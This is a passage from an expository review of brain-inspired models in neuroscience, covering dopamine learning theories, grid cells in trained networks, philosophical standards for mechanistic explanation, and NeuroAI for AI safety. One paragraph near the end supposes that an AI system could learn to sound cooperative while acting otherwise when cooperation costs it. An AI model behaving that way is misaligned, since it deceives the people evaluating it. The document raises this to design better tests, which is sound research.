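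The newest evidence concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave mice identical pairings of a tone with sugar water, about 60 seconds apart for one group and 600 seconds apart for another. The 60-second group needed 94 pairings to learn and the 600-second group needed 8.8, so both learned in about an hour and a half of training despite the roughly tenfold difference in pairings. When only half the tones led to a reward, mice needed about half as many rewards to learn.

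ANCCR predicts this because it updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives, and each update has to count for more when rewards are rare. The rule failed at very long gaps. Mice that waited an hour between rewards needed 3.6 pairs, while the rule predicted 1.3.

Burke and colleagues also found that dopamine responses to the tone appeared long before the dips at missing rewards. The responses appeared after an average of 25 unrewarded trials, and the dips after 107. In the worked example, the two instead grow together.

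A standard temporal-difference model fitted the learning times badly. When Burke and colleagues added a rule that scales the model's learning rate by the time between rewards, it fitted almost as well as ANCCR. They call the rule ad hoc, which is fair because nothing else in temporal-difference learning suggests it. But they are from the laboratory that created ANCCR, and they did not test Qian and colleagues' version of the temporal-difference model. Other researchers have proposed that dopamine mainly signals how noticeable an event is, or sets how fast an animal learns.

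Researchers disagree about whether the temporal-difference equation is the right description of the dopamine signal, but this dispute does not undermine the results from 1997. Dopamine cells respond to unexpected rewards, start to respond to cues that predict rewards, and affect what animals learn. Every serious rival theory has to account for these findings.

### Grid cells

An animal walking in the dark can keep track of where it is by adding up its own movements, which researchers call path integration:

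new position = old position + velocity × time

In 2005 Torkel Hafting, May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues described cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that each fire at many places in a room. The places where one of these grid cells fires form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Grid cells belong to separate groups, called modules, whose cells share the same spacing and orientation. The spacing increases by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire at only one or a few spots in most rooms.

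In 2018 two teams reported grid-like patterns in artificial networks. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to work out their position from their speed and direction. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind did the same as part of a larger program that could find its way around a virtual maze. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of such theories, notes that Cueva and Wei's grids were often square and that critics doubted DeepMind's were any more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

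In 2019, Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues obtained hexagonal grids and developed a mathematical theory of why they form. All these studies seemed to support the idea that the brain may have grid cells because it needs to do path integration, since networks develop grid cells when they learn to do it. Yamins gave a similar explanation for the visual cortex.

### Training 11,000 networks

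In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this explanation by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration in a simulated 2.2-metre square arena. They varied the type of network, the training method and the form of the output, mostly staying close to settings that had produced grids before. Most networks learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed grids, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if just one of its units scored above a threshold for grid-like activity.

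Whether a network developed grids depended on the form of its output. Networks that gave their position as coordinates, or as a distance and a direction, did not develop them. Networks trained to reproduce simulated place cells also failed to develop grids when the cells' activity only faded with distance from a central spot. Grids appeared when the simulated place cells also had a ring of inhibition around that spot, which real place cells do not have.

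The mathematics shows why the ring matters. Suppose the central spot has width *w*, the inhibition has width 2*w*, and the two cancel out over the whole arena. The strength of a wave that repeats at spatial frequency *k* is then proportional to:

exp(−*k*²*w*²/2) − exp(−2*k*²*w*²)

This is zero when *k* is zero and largest when *kw* is about 0.96, which gives a wave that repeats every 6.5*w*. Training strengthens that wave, and several such waves at different angles combine into a grid. Without the inhibition, only the first term remains, and it is largest when *k* is zero, which means there is no repeating pattern.

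The width *w* therefore also controls the spacing of the grid. If *w* is 12 centimetres, the wave repeats about every 78 centimetres, and doubling *w* doubles that distance. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that spacing increased with *w* in trained networks. Because the programmer chooses *w*, the networks cannot predict the spacing in an animal's brain. Almost all the networks that had grids had only one module. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells several spots of different sizes, as real place cells have, the networks still tracked their position well but the grids disappeared.

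Whether grids appeared depended even on the exact formula used to calculate the spot and its ring. Sorscher and colleagues described one formula in their papers but used another in their code, and the one in the papers did not produce grids. A further search of 1,086 runs used settings for which the theory allows grids, but only one run did better than networks using the formula from the code. Two other runs with the same settings as that one, but different random starting points, failed.

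Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory had already specified which outputs would produce grids, and that grids reliably appeared with those outputs. Most of the failures came from settings in which the theory predicted no grids.

This is a good answer to the claim that grids are rare, because the proportion of networks with grids depends on which settings a researcher tries. It is a weaker answer to the 1,086 runs, which Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen to fit the theory, and it does not explain why the brain would have outputs of the required kind. In a follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that the grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

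Researchers later tried to obtain grids without building them into the output. In *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), William Dorrell and colleagues started from the fact that movements combine the same way everywhere. A step north followed by a step south returns an animal to where it started. They also required that firing rates not be negative, that activity be limited and that different positions have distinct codes. The best solution had several modules of hexagonal grid cells. In 2023, Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues also produced several modules by training a network with different goals and no simulated place cells.

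The 2026 review still favours path integration as part of the explanation. Networks that only need to encode position efficiently can also develop hexagonal grids, but the grids of different cells point in different directions. Path integration aligns them, as they are aligned within a module in the brain. The original idea may therefore be partly right, although path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells.

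### Why the dopamine case is stronger

The prediction-error equation has only two adjustable numbers, the learning rate and the discount, and neither can turn the dip at a missing reward into a burst. The networks' designers made many more choices, some of which determined whether a grid appeared at all. But dopamine researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they represent time. The cases are most alike in this respect, and critics of the dopamine theory are right to concentrate on it.

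Experiments on living animals have also tested the dopamine theory more directly. Steinberg's team created a prediction error in rats, and the rats learned from it. In a similar experiment on grid cells in 2018, Mariana Gil, Kevin Allen and colleagues genetically disrupted the cells in mice, and the mice became worse at path integration. This suggests that animals use grid cells to track their position, but it does not show that learning to track position produces the cells.

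Rival theories of dopamine predict different results in particular experiments, so experiments on mice can help to decide between them. Theories of grid cells mostly predict the same hexagonal firing patterns, which were known before the networks were built, so another network that produces them adds little. A high score for predicting brain activity may not settle the matter either. In 2021 Aran Nayebi, Yamins and colleagues found that some of these networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks scored well because their activity varied in many independent ways, which gives a regression more patterns to combine when fitting the recordings, but they call their evidence preliminary.

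An older type of grid-cell model has made better predictions. In the attractor models of the 2000s, theorists worked out by hand how cells could connect to hold a stable pattern of activity, which shifts as the animal moves. If these models are right, two cells in a module that fire together in one room should also fire together in another room, and even during sleep, when the animal is not moving. The combined activity of a module should also trace out the surface of a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Experimenters later confirmed these predictions, and Richard Gardner, Edvard Moser and colleagues reported the torus in 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues think trained networks should have to pass tests like these.

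## What would make a brain-inspired model an explanation of cognition?

The attractor models of grid cells correctly predicted a torus in the cells' activity, but a model can predict well without explaining anything. Sailors used tide tables centuries before Newton showed that the moon's gravity raises the tides. People compiled the early tables from records of past high waters, and the tables worked without explaining why the sea rises. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what a model of the brain needs, beyond accurate predictions, to count as an explanation.

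### Matching the parts

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables stand for parts, activities or features of the mechanism responsible, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adopts the usual definition of a mechanistic explanation as a description of the organised entities and activities that produce or maintain a phenomenon.

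One of Kaplan and Craver's examples of a model that fails this standard describes people wagging their two index fingers. If people move their fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, at some point the fingers switch to moving in mirror image. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with an equation:

dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

Here φ measures how far the fingers are out of step. It is 0 for mirror movement and π for parallel movement, and the ratio of *b* to *a* falls as people speed up. A small disturbance to parallel movement grows at the rate *a* − 4*b*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, the rate is −1 and the disturbance dies out. If *b* falls to 0.2, the rate is +0.2, so the disturbance grows until the fingers switch to mirror movement. The rate for mirror movement is −*a* − 4*b*, which is always negative, so mirror movement stays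 stable at any speed.

The equation also implies that the movements become more variable just before the switch, and experiments confirmed this. But *a* and *b* do not stand for anything in the muscles, spinal cord or brain, so Kaplan and Craver regard the equation as a description rather than an explanation. Its defenders reply that a general law counts as an explanation if it predicts behaviour under new conditions.

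Kaplan and Craver argued in a later paper that an explanation needs only the details that make a difference to the phenomenon, not every detail. Jeffress's circuit meets their standard in barn owls, because its delay lines and coincidence detectors correspond to fibres and cells in the owl's brainstem.

The standard may be hard to apply to other behaviours. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) points out that many mechanistic models represent processes that nobody can measure at the same time, and some are too abstract to measure even in principle. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, argues that some behaviours may be impossible to match to brain measurements because the problem is too complex. If so, some behaviours may never have an explanation of this kind, but a good description of them would still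 not count as one.

### Matching the procedure

Functionalists define mental states by what those states do, regardless of what they are made of. On this view, a model can explain a mental capacity by specifying the right procedure, even if none of its parts resembles brain tissue.

Normalisation, a calculation that seems to occur in several senses and species, makes this view attractive. Each cell's response depends on its own input relative to the total input of a group of cells:

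response = own input / (constant + total input)

Suppose the constant is 10 and a cell receives an input of 30. If its neighbours receive nothing, its response is 30/(10 + 30), or 0.75. If they receive a total of 60, its response falls to 30/(10 + 30 + 60), or 0.3. If every input then doubles, its response is 60/(10 + 60 + 120), or about 0.32. The cells therefore still signal the relative strength of their inputs when a scene gets brighter or a smell gets stronger. In the fruit fly's sense of smell, the division seems to come from inhibition at the ends of the incoming fibres, while the visual cortex of mammals appears to use other mechanisms.

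Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, argued in 2014 that such an equation can explain why cells respond as they do by showing what the calculation is useful for, without describing any one mechanism. Kaplan and Craver could answer that this usefulness does not explain how a particular animal's cells do the division. Both points seem right, because why cells do this calculation is a separate question from how they carry it out.

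Functionalists still require a model to share the brain's procedure as well as its outputs. Researchers who study artificial networks can check this using what *Mechanistic?* (2024) calls causal abstraction, the idea that a simple causal model can faithfully simplify a more detailed one. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. The researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 4 and on 5 + 3 + 6, then puts the internal activity that supposedly represents 5 + 3 into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 8 + 4 = 12 instead of 7. Nobody can yet transplant a pattern of activity this precisely between two moments in a living brain, so functionalists who study people usually have to rely on weaker evidence.

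### Matching at the right level of detail

The philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins accept that a model's parts should correspond to the brain's, but argue that neural networks can meet this requirement at a suitable level of abstraction. No two monkeys have matching sets of cells, so a good model of monkey vision does not need one unit for each cell of a particular monkey. Cao and Yamins would instead compare groups of units with groups of cells, and check whether they match as closely as the same brain area matches between two animals.

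They also give a reason to expect a network and a brain to be alike. Many procedures can tell a bright picture from a dark one, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle. The harder the task, the fewer the solutions, and the more likely it is that a network and a brain have found similar ones. That would support Yamins's explanation of why the visual cortex responds as it does.

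The evidence that performing a task well makes a network resemble the brain is mixed. For a while, networks that recognised objects better also predicted monkey brain activity better, but then the relationship weakened. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly networks had the same wiring and almost the same error on the motion task, yet some of them reversed a cell's preferred direction. Cao and Yamins could reply that the task was too easy to force a single solution, but researchers don't know in advance how hard a task has to be. Current networks also do badly by Cao and Yamins's own standard, because researchers can predict two monkeys' neurons from each other about equally well but do worse when they predict a network's units from a monkey's neurons.

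Chirimuuta argued in a 2021 paper that the networks that best predict neural responses are harder to understand than the simpler models they replace, so better prediction may mean less understanding. Her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) points out that experimenters, like modellers, simplify the brain, for example by anaesthetising the animal or showing it only bars of light. A model may therefore describe the brain accurately in these conditions but not in ordinary life. She considers the comparison of brains to computers a useful analogy that researchers should not take literally. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, whose author also wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), similarly accepts computational models as tools for studying neural systems but rejects the claim that those systems literally compute.

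Researchers can sometimes measure what a model loses by leaving out detail. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues left out neuropeptides and missed a cell type that seems to need them, but most of its other predictions were correct. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) recommends that experimenters add variables that might interact with the ones they are studying and allow more variety in the conditions they already test. This would show where a simplified theory stops working.

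The standards give different verdicts on two models from earlier sections:

| Standard | Jeffress's circuit as a model of the barn owl | Convolutional network as a model of monkey vision |
|---|---|---|
| Parts match (Kaplan and Craver) | Yes | Partly: layers roughly resemble visual areas, but shared weights have no known counterpart |
| Procedure matches (functionalism) | Yes: both detect coincidences between delayed signals | Unknown |
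| Populations match as well as two animals do (Cao and Yamins) | Probably, since the arrangement recurs from owl to owl | Not yet: many units have no match in the recorded neurons |

### From a good fit to a mechanism

Whichever standard one chooses, somebody has to infer from the data that a model meets it. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote out this inference in formal logic. They found that many published arguments seem to have this form:

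If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do. This model correlates with them, so it does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, because different mechanisms can produce the same results. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that both tell the time and look identical from the front, one with clockwork inside and the other with a microchip. It would be a mistake to conclude from these similarities that the digital clock needs winding.

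The reverse premise, that a model will correlate with the data if it does what humans do, is more believable. But this premise and a good correlation do not imply that the model does what humans do. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that it rained because the street is wet, when someone may have washed the street.

Guest and Martin also think researchers treat successes and failures unequally. A change too small for people to see can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who had taken a good correlation as evidence that networks work like people rarely treat such a failure as evidence against that view. They usually suggest changing the network or its training.

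Scientists can reply that they are weighing evidence and have no need of a logical proof. A wet street does make rain more likely. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation, a normal part of science, has the same logical form as the fallacy. The useful question is therefore how much a good fit should raise our confidence, which Bayes' rule can answer:

P(match given pass) = *m* × prior / (*m* × prior + *n* × (1 − prior))

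Here *m* is the chance that a model with the right mechanism passes the test, *n* is the chance that a model with the wrong mechanism passes, and the prior is the probability of a match before the test. Suppose the prior is 0.2 and models with the right mechanism pass 90% of the time:

| Wrong models that pass | Probability of a match after passing | Probability of a match after failing |
|---|---|---|
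| 80% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

In the first row, passing barely changes the probability, because 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64) is only 0.22. It would take 19 independent tests of this kind to provide as much evidence as the single test in the second row, but many benchmarks use similar photographs, so their results are far from independent.

Failing the easy test almost halves the probability, so researchers who rely on easy tests should pay more attention to failures than to successes. This supports Guest and Martin's complaint.

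Guest and Martin respond that probabilistic arguments, like logical ones, need premises that are true of the world. The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Researchers can estimate how often wrong models pass by testing models they know to be wrong. Hadidi and colleagues did this by showing that a model with no information about language could match GPT2-XL's brain predictions. The prior is harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of all the mechanisms a brain might use.

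### A theorem about copying human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no practical method could learn to behave like a person from data, and that any AI system built in the near future is therefore at best a "decoy" that will mislead people who study the mind.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free examples of situations paired with human behaviour. Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The program has to fit in the available memory, and for a situation *s* it has to meet a very low bar:

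P(behaviour is humanlike) ≥ humanlike behaviours / possible behaviours + ε(*n*)

Here, *n* is the length of a situation's description, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that can shrink as *n* grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If people might do 10 of 1,000 possible things in a situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², the program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so is not negligible.

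Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it eventually grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Their conclusion relies on a standard assumption in computer science that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.

The proof uses an artificial problem about strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a small, fast program can get every label right, or no small program can do noticeably better than chance, and the task is to find out which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved results that imply this is intractable. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new strings. If one of them did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise it almost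 certainly doesn't. The method would therefore solve quickly a problem that has no fast solution, so no such method can exist.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) of the University of Toronto objects to the proof's step from strings to human behaviour. Guerzhoy points out that the proof requires a method that can learn from any data a fast program could generate. Human behaviour is much more structured than that. For example, people playing chess follow its rules, and the scenes people respond to have the regularities of natural images.

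Something must be wrong with the step from the theorem to the claim about people, because the same reasoning would make feasible tasks infeasible. It would apply to labelling the photographs in ImageNet, which networks have learned to do, and even to judging whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Some problems in a hard family are easy because of their particular structure, and networks often succeed because their design suits the structure of their data.

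Van Rooij and colleagues argued that the real task must be even harder than Dr Ingenia's, because real data are messy and incomplete. Guerzhoy answers that their version of the task is easier in those respects but harder in another, because it allows any pattern in the data. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, but he thinks a proof that it isn't would need to define "humanlike" precisely and explain which learning methods suit human data.

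This objection seems decisive against the paper's main claim. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes what remains as a proof that some functions are not learnable, given standard assumptions.

Guerzhoy's second argument is that physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either the standard assumption is false or an astronomically unlikely event occurred. This argument is less convincing against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution never had to copy a given set of human behaviours from examples.

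Even if the theorem applied to human data, it would not limit what AI can do, because it concerns resemblance to people, and a system can be better than people at a task without resembling them. Artificial networks already beat people at chess and Go and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems, often in ways no person would.

Van Rooij and colleagues also reject what they call "makeism", the belief that building a thinking machine is enough to explain thinking. This criticism does not depend on the theorem. They use the example of sorting a list. As with the cash register, building one machine that does the job does not show how another one does it.

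They would rather use computer science to check whether theories of the mind are feasible. Suppose a theory says that people weigh every combination of 30 yes-or-no possibilities before deciding. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations, so the theory is probably wrong and needs a way to avoid checking most of them. This approach can rule out a theory before anyone runs an experiment, but many feasible theories will remain. Van Rooij accepts that such work is slow. In a Radboud University statement about a 2026 paper with Guest, van Rooij warned against relying on AI as if it were "a cheat code".

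### A research programme judged over time

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) defends the use of neural networks against the charge that researchers explain away the networks' failures. The paper follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists work within research programmes. A programme has a core of assumptions that its members rarely question, surrounded by a "belt" of more specific hypotheses that they test and replace. A healthy programme keeps producing new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, while a degenerating one keeps confirming much the same ideas.

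Doerig and colleagues take the core to be the idea, shared by Golan, that neural networks are a language for stating theories. The belt contains particular designs, training data, goals and learning rules. A failure such as the panda labelled as a gibbon points to something that future networks need.

They compare this to astronomy. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before they doubted the laws. This worked for Uranus, whose orbit led them to Neptune in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit. Both proposals looked reasonable at the time, but nobody could find the second planet, and Mercury's orbit only made sense after Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

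A modeller who repairs a network after a failure could be in either situation. The repair is more convincing if it also predicts something researchers had not used to design it. By this measure, the programme has had successes, such as the artificial images that made neurons in monkeys' visual cortex respond more strongly than natural images did.

According to Doerig and colleagues, a good model should specify the computations, make testable predictions about behaviour and neural activity, work in complex settings, start from natural sensory input, and show how learning, development and evolution could produce it. They think neural networks are well suited to this because a single network can address all these demands. That is a good reason to use them. But if networks are a language for stating theories, a flexible enough language can be used to state wrong theories as well as right ones,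 so the usefulness of networks does not show that any particular theory is true.

Toneva proposes treating AI models as "model organisms" because they differ from traditional models, into which researchers build the mechanism they want to test. In a large language model, the mechanism emerges during training, so researchers have to discover it before they can ask whether the brain has something similar.

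Toneva's team found that language models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex while people listened to speech. Longer written words usually have more speech sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters can predict activity in a brain area that responds to those sounds. When the team located and disrupted the information about word length inside the model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

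The experiment measured a correlation and tested why it existed. But the researchers suspected word length because they understood the auditory cortex fairly well, and in a less familiar area they might not have known what to remove.

Toneva also reports that brain-tuned models can predict brain activity for new people and new stories. Like other networks trained on brain recordings, they may summarise the activity without explaining it. They are more useful if researchers can identify what tuning changed in the models and test whether people's brains work the same way.

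### What learning machines suggest about human learning

A more cautious approach is to use AI to learn what is possible. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) asks what follows if today's AI systems are useful models of human learning, without claiming that they are. His answer supports a modest version of associationism, the view that brains learn by gradually forming and adjusting associations in response to experience.

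His main evidence is that very different AI systems rely on supervised learning, in which a program learns by comparing its answers with correct ones. Engineers have found ways to do this without a teacher. Language models can compare their predictions with the text itself, and chess programs can use temporal-difference learning. For an image generator, engineers add random noise to a picture and train the network to predict the noise.

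Critics of associationism had argued that gradual learning of this kind was too weak to produce structured thought. Rothschild thinks AI has largely defeated that argument, and this seems right. One working example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, even if the example is nothing like a brain. His conclusion also does not depend on whether brains use backpropagation, because it concerns the general form of learning.

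He sets three limits on his conclusion. Although it is produced by gradual training, a language model can work through a problem step by step in a way that looks much more like reasoning than conditioning. The systems also depend on designs, such as the transformer, that earlier associationists never imagined. Finally, a shared learning mechanism is compatible with inborn expectations about number, space or other people, so the success of AI does not show that babies start as blank slates.

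The argument gives much less support to the claim that people actually learn this way. Engineers looked for problems they could turn into supervised learning, so the range of successes partly reflects their ingenuity. Developers also train large language models on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times the around 100 million that a child may hear by adolescence.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) argues that current AI cannot learn as humans do. It proposes a system that learns by observing and by acting, and uses internal signals to decide when to switch between the two. Children choose what to look at and what to try next, so a theory of how they learn should explain those choices.

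### From brains to machines

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) reason in the opposite direction, hoping to make AI safer by giving it some useful human properties. People usually perceive things reliably in unfamiliar conditions, explore safely, understand what a speaker means when the words are ambiguous, and cooperate. The paper evaluates seven ways to transfer such properties, including copying the brain's sensory representations, training AI on brain recordings, and working out which goals guide the brain's learning.

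Mineault and colleagues know that people also fight wars and favour their own groups. They therefore want to copy selected properties, and prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing what an AI system can do.

This inference has a gap much like the one Guest and Martin found. Engineers may copy one feature of the brain when a different one makes people robust. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety.

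To find out whether a property has transferred, researchers have to test that property directly. In 2019 Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained an image network to represent pictures as similar when they produced similar activity in a mouse's visual cortex. The network performed better on noisy and deliberately misleading images. That is encouraging, but almost any extra constraint during training can make a network more robust. A good comparison would use a second network trained in the same way on scrambled brain data. If only the network trained on the real data resists new kinds of misleading images, the brain data probably contributed something specific.

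Cooperation would be harder to test because a system could learn to sound cooperative without behaving that way when cooperating puts it at a disadvantage. Similarity to brain recordings would not be enough, so researchers would need to put the system in unfamiliar situations where helping someone conflicts with its own goal, and compare it with an equally capable system not trained on brain data.

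### Tests for a claim of explanation

Anyone who claims that a brain-inspired model explains part of cognition should be able to answer these questions:

1. **What does each part stand for?** The modeller should name the phenomenon and the level of analysis, and say which parts of the model correspond to something in the brain and which are only there for convenience.
2. **Would a wrong model pass the same test?** Researchers can check by including models that they know lack the proposed mechanism.
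3. **Does the model still work when conditions change?** It should handle new stimuli, tasks and individuals across the range that the theory is supposed to cover.
4. **Does it fail as people or animals do?** Its errors, limits and course of learning should match, wherever the theory makes a claim about them.
5. **Do interventions agree?** Changing a part of the model should have the same effect as changing its counterpart in the brain.
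6. **Does the brain-inspired feature matter?** The match should get worse when researchers replace that feature with an equally complex alternative.
7. **What result would count against it?** The modeller should say so before the experiment, and any later repair should predict something new.
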